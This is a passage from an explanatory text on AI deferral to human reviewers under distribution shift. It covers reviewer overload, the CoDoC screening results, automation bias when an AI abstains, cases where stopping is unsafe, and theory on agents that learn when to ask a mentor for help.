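If the company instead loosens the threshold until the system flags only 500 of the 3,000 doubtful cases, the other 2,500 answers go out unchecked. The company is then less cautious when it most needs caution. The 3,000 cases contain 750 errors. Reviewers would see 500 of them with a perfect ranking, missing 250, but only 125 with a random ranking, missing 625. Before the shift, reviewers caught every error among the flagged cases.

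Hiring enough reviewers for 3,000 cases would solve the problem, but on ordinary days they would be busy only 13% of the time. Asking the existing reviewers to work six times as fast would probably make them less accurate. In Kalai and Kanade's bound, every abstention carries the same penalty, but here the harm from each abstention jumps after the 500th case, because each further case displaces another.

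*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied a conservation project's system for detecting whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contain an animal. The system defers to a person when its score falls between two thresholds, which the researchers chose to maximise accuracy while limiting the share of deferred photographs. At a deferral rate of 1%, people would have to check about 1,000 photographs a month instead of 109,000, taking at most 3 hours instead of 302. But the limit applies only to the data used to choose the thresholds. If new cameras or an unusual season raised the rate to 30% with the same thresholds, people would have to check about 33,000 photographs a month, taking up to 91 hours.

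### Deferral in medical screening

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) tested a system called CoDoC on past screening records. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and uses only its confidence score. It learns from cases with a known diagnosis and a recorded clinical opinion in which score ranges clinicians do better than the AI, then defers new cases in those ranges to clinicians.

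The table gives sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the screening flags, followed by specificity.

| Screening data | Clinicians | AI alone | AI with CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, deferral to the usual two readers | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| US mammograms from a population new to the AI | 50.0% / 88.0% | 48.3% / 86.3% | 50.0% / 91.2% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, manufacturer 3 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
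| Tuberculosis X-rays, manufacturer 5 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

In the UK data, CoDoC matched the cancer detection of the standard process, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. It would have recalled 41 women per 1,000 for further tests instead of 48, and cut the average number of readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. It also improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every radiologist whose decisions it had not learned from.

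The US result is the most relevant to distribution shift. The AI did worse on the new population, yet combining it with the radiologists beat either alone and roughly halved the number of readings. However, Dvijotham and colleagues first refitted the deferral rule on up to 8,783 cases from the new population, so the result doesn't show that the old rule would have worked unchanged. As few as 40 cases were enough for some improvement, so a hospital that can wait for confirmed diagnoses could repair its deferral rule with a little local data.

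CoDoC brought no significant improvement for two of the five tuberculosis systems, including manufacturer 5's. To test whether a better deferral rule could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues fitted one to the test data itself, with up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even with this unfair advantage, the rule barely improved on the AI alone. The AI was markedly more accurate than the radiologists, and its confidence score did not identify enough cases where they would have done better. For the same reason, human review may become less useful as models improve, unless the reviewer has information that the model lacks.

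A newer system for staging liver scarring from CT scans combines deferral with a method that adapts the model to new data. According to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, it reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%. On a measure similar to AUROC but designed for several ordered stages of disease, it scored 0.92 on internal test data and 0.87 and 0.86 on two external sets. These results are encouraging for deferral under shift, but they are also partly evidence for robustness, because the model itself adapts.

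Dvijotham and colleagues combined the AI's output with opinions that clinicians had already recorded. Those clinicians did not know which cases were difficult for the AI, and knowing this might have changed their answers.

### How a handover affects the reviewer

Bondi and colleagues tested this with 198 people recruited online. Each person looked at 80 photographs that the camera system had deferred and judged whether an animal was present. The system's prediction was right for half of the photographs. Some came with a note that the AI had deferred, some with its prediction, some with both and some with neither.

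People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that this message made them concentrate harder. Seeing the AI's prediction lowered overall accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. When the prediction was wrong and people saw it without being told that the AI had deferred, they were right only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

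The AI and the reviewers also tended to fail on the same photographs. Without seeing a prediction, people correctly classified 66.3% of the photographs the AI had got right, but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong. In the project's earlier data, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time. The participants and the mix of photographs differed, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a reviewer's average accuracy can greatly overstate how much they will help on the cases the AI passes to them.

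Jabbour, Fouhey and Banovic (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, compared clinicians working without AI, with AI, and with AI that sometimes abstained. Inaccurate predictions made the clinicians less accurate, and hiding those predictions partly prevented this. But when clinicians learned that the AI had abstained, they missed significantly more conditions that needed treatment, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before. Perhaps some took the abstention as a sign that there was nothing to find.

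A note that helped people spot animals may therefore not help doctors spot disease. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for other datasets or more expert reviewers. A hospital would have to test the whole arrangement with its own staff, and a test on familiar cases might not predict how staff would respond to a sudden rise in deferrals.

### When stopping is not safe

A mammogram can usually be set aside until a radiologist is free, but a car keeps moving while the driver takes over. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), it travels 240 metres if the driver needs eight seconds. If nobody takes over and the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the usual limit in the European rules, it needs 7.5 seconds and about 113 metres to stop. While braking, it must still steer using the same cameras whose poor view may have triggered the request for the driver to take over.

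Software agents can face a similar problem. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and deletes each original after copying it. If it stops halfway, neither database is complete. It could call an engineer, but customers may be unable to use the service in the meantime. It could also try to reverse the work, but it could get that wrong too.

Chow's rule still applies if the penalty for stopping depends on the situation. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a failed migration, 0.05 for declining to start, and 0.4 for stopping halfway. The agent should start only if its chance of success is above 95%, but once halfway it should continue if the chance is above 60%. An agent with a 70% chance should therefore decline to start, but continue if it is already halfway. This makes the forecast before starting especially important, and agents have proved badly overconfident in those forecasts.

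Engineers can make stopping safer by planning for it. An agent moving records could copy them all, check the copies and delete the originals only at the end, so that it could stop at almost any earlier point without harm. A car could slow down in worsening fog while it still has a clear view of somewhere to pull over. These plans reduce how much the system has to do correctly under distribution shift.

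### Learning when to ask

Theorists have studied how a system could learn from the people it asks, so that it needs them less over time. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a strict version of this task. For each input, the learner must either give an answer accurate to within ε or reply "I don't know", after which it observes the correct answer, sometimes with noise. The chance that it ever gives an inaccurate answer must be at most δ, and the number of times it says "I don't know" must be limited. An adversary may choose the inputs, so the guarantee holds however they shift.

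In one example, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One patron starts a fight whenever present, unless a second patron is there to keep the peace. With 10 patrons, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The owner makes a prediction only if every pair that is still possible implies the same outcome. Otherwise the owner says "I don't know", watches what happens and rules out at least one pair. This can happen at most 89 times, whereas an owner who memorised the outcome for every group of patrons might need 1,024 observations.

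The guarantee holds only if the true rule is among those the learner considers. If two patrons start fights, the owner could rule out the wrong pairs and become confidently mistaken. Never being wrong can also require a huge number of questions. Suppose the answer is "yes" only when every condition on an unknown list holds, and the list is drawn from n possible conditions. A learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that may not guess can need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions. With 40 possible conditions, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the second can need about a million questions.

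*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) considers an agent that must also choose actions. The agent gives a probability to each of many models of the world and keeps the most probable ones until they cover, say, 95% of the total. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among those models. Because such an agent would avoid anything new, it can defer to a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. It is more likely to defer when the mentor might achieve much more than its own cautious plan would.

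Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will also, with high probability, never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, even if its designers don't know how to define that kind of event. But the mentor can still cause one. The proofs also assume that the true world and the mentor's behaviour are both among the models the agent considers. A class of models broad enough to make this assumption plausible also makes the calculations intractable.

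*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) avoids Bayesian calculations and focuses on irreparable mistakes. It measures success by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An agent with a 99.9% chance at every step has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe.

Their first result is that if an agent asks its mentor about a shrinking share of situations, in the worst case it becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always have avoided one. There can be so many unrelated kinds of situation that the agent never asks about most of them and has to guess.

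To do better, the agent needs to know that the mentor's policy belongs to a class it can learn, and experience has to carry over between similar situations. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation x, and π(x) the mentor's action there. Plaut and colleagues assume that for some constant L,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

The right side is L times the distance between the two situations. If L is 2 and the distance is 0.01, using the mentor's action from the other situation changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 2 percentage points.

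The agent learns to imitate the mentor, partly by asking for help at random moments. Before taking an action, it also asks if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action. Imitation keeps mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each mistake. Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent's added risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both go to zero over time.

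The share of steps on which the agent asks a question can fall very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the limit on questions over T steps grows roughly as T to the power of (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit for a million steps is 100,000 questions when n is 1 and about 720,000 when n is 10. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to actions that permanently change the agent's environment, such as deleting a database record. The share of steps with a question also goes to zero in that setting.

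The assumptions about similarity and the mentor are both hard to meet. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an OOD detector could measure how similar two situations are. But the network described earlier had overlapping features for dogs and cats, so a detector based on it would often rate an unfamiliar dog as close to a familiar cat, and the agent would not ask for help. The mentor in the 2024 theorem follows a fixed policy and answers at once, unlike radiologists who become less accurate over a morning. The agent is also guaranteed only to become nearly as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues say that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for that purpose at all.

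These theorems limit how many questions the agent asks over a long period, but not how many it asks at once. After a large shift, most situations may be far from anything the agent has asked about. The agent would then be right to ask about nearly all of them, even if the mentor had time to answer only 500 a day.
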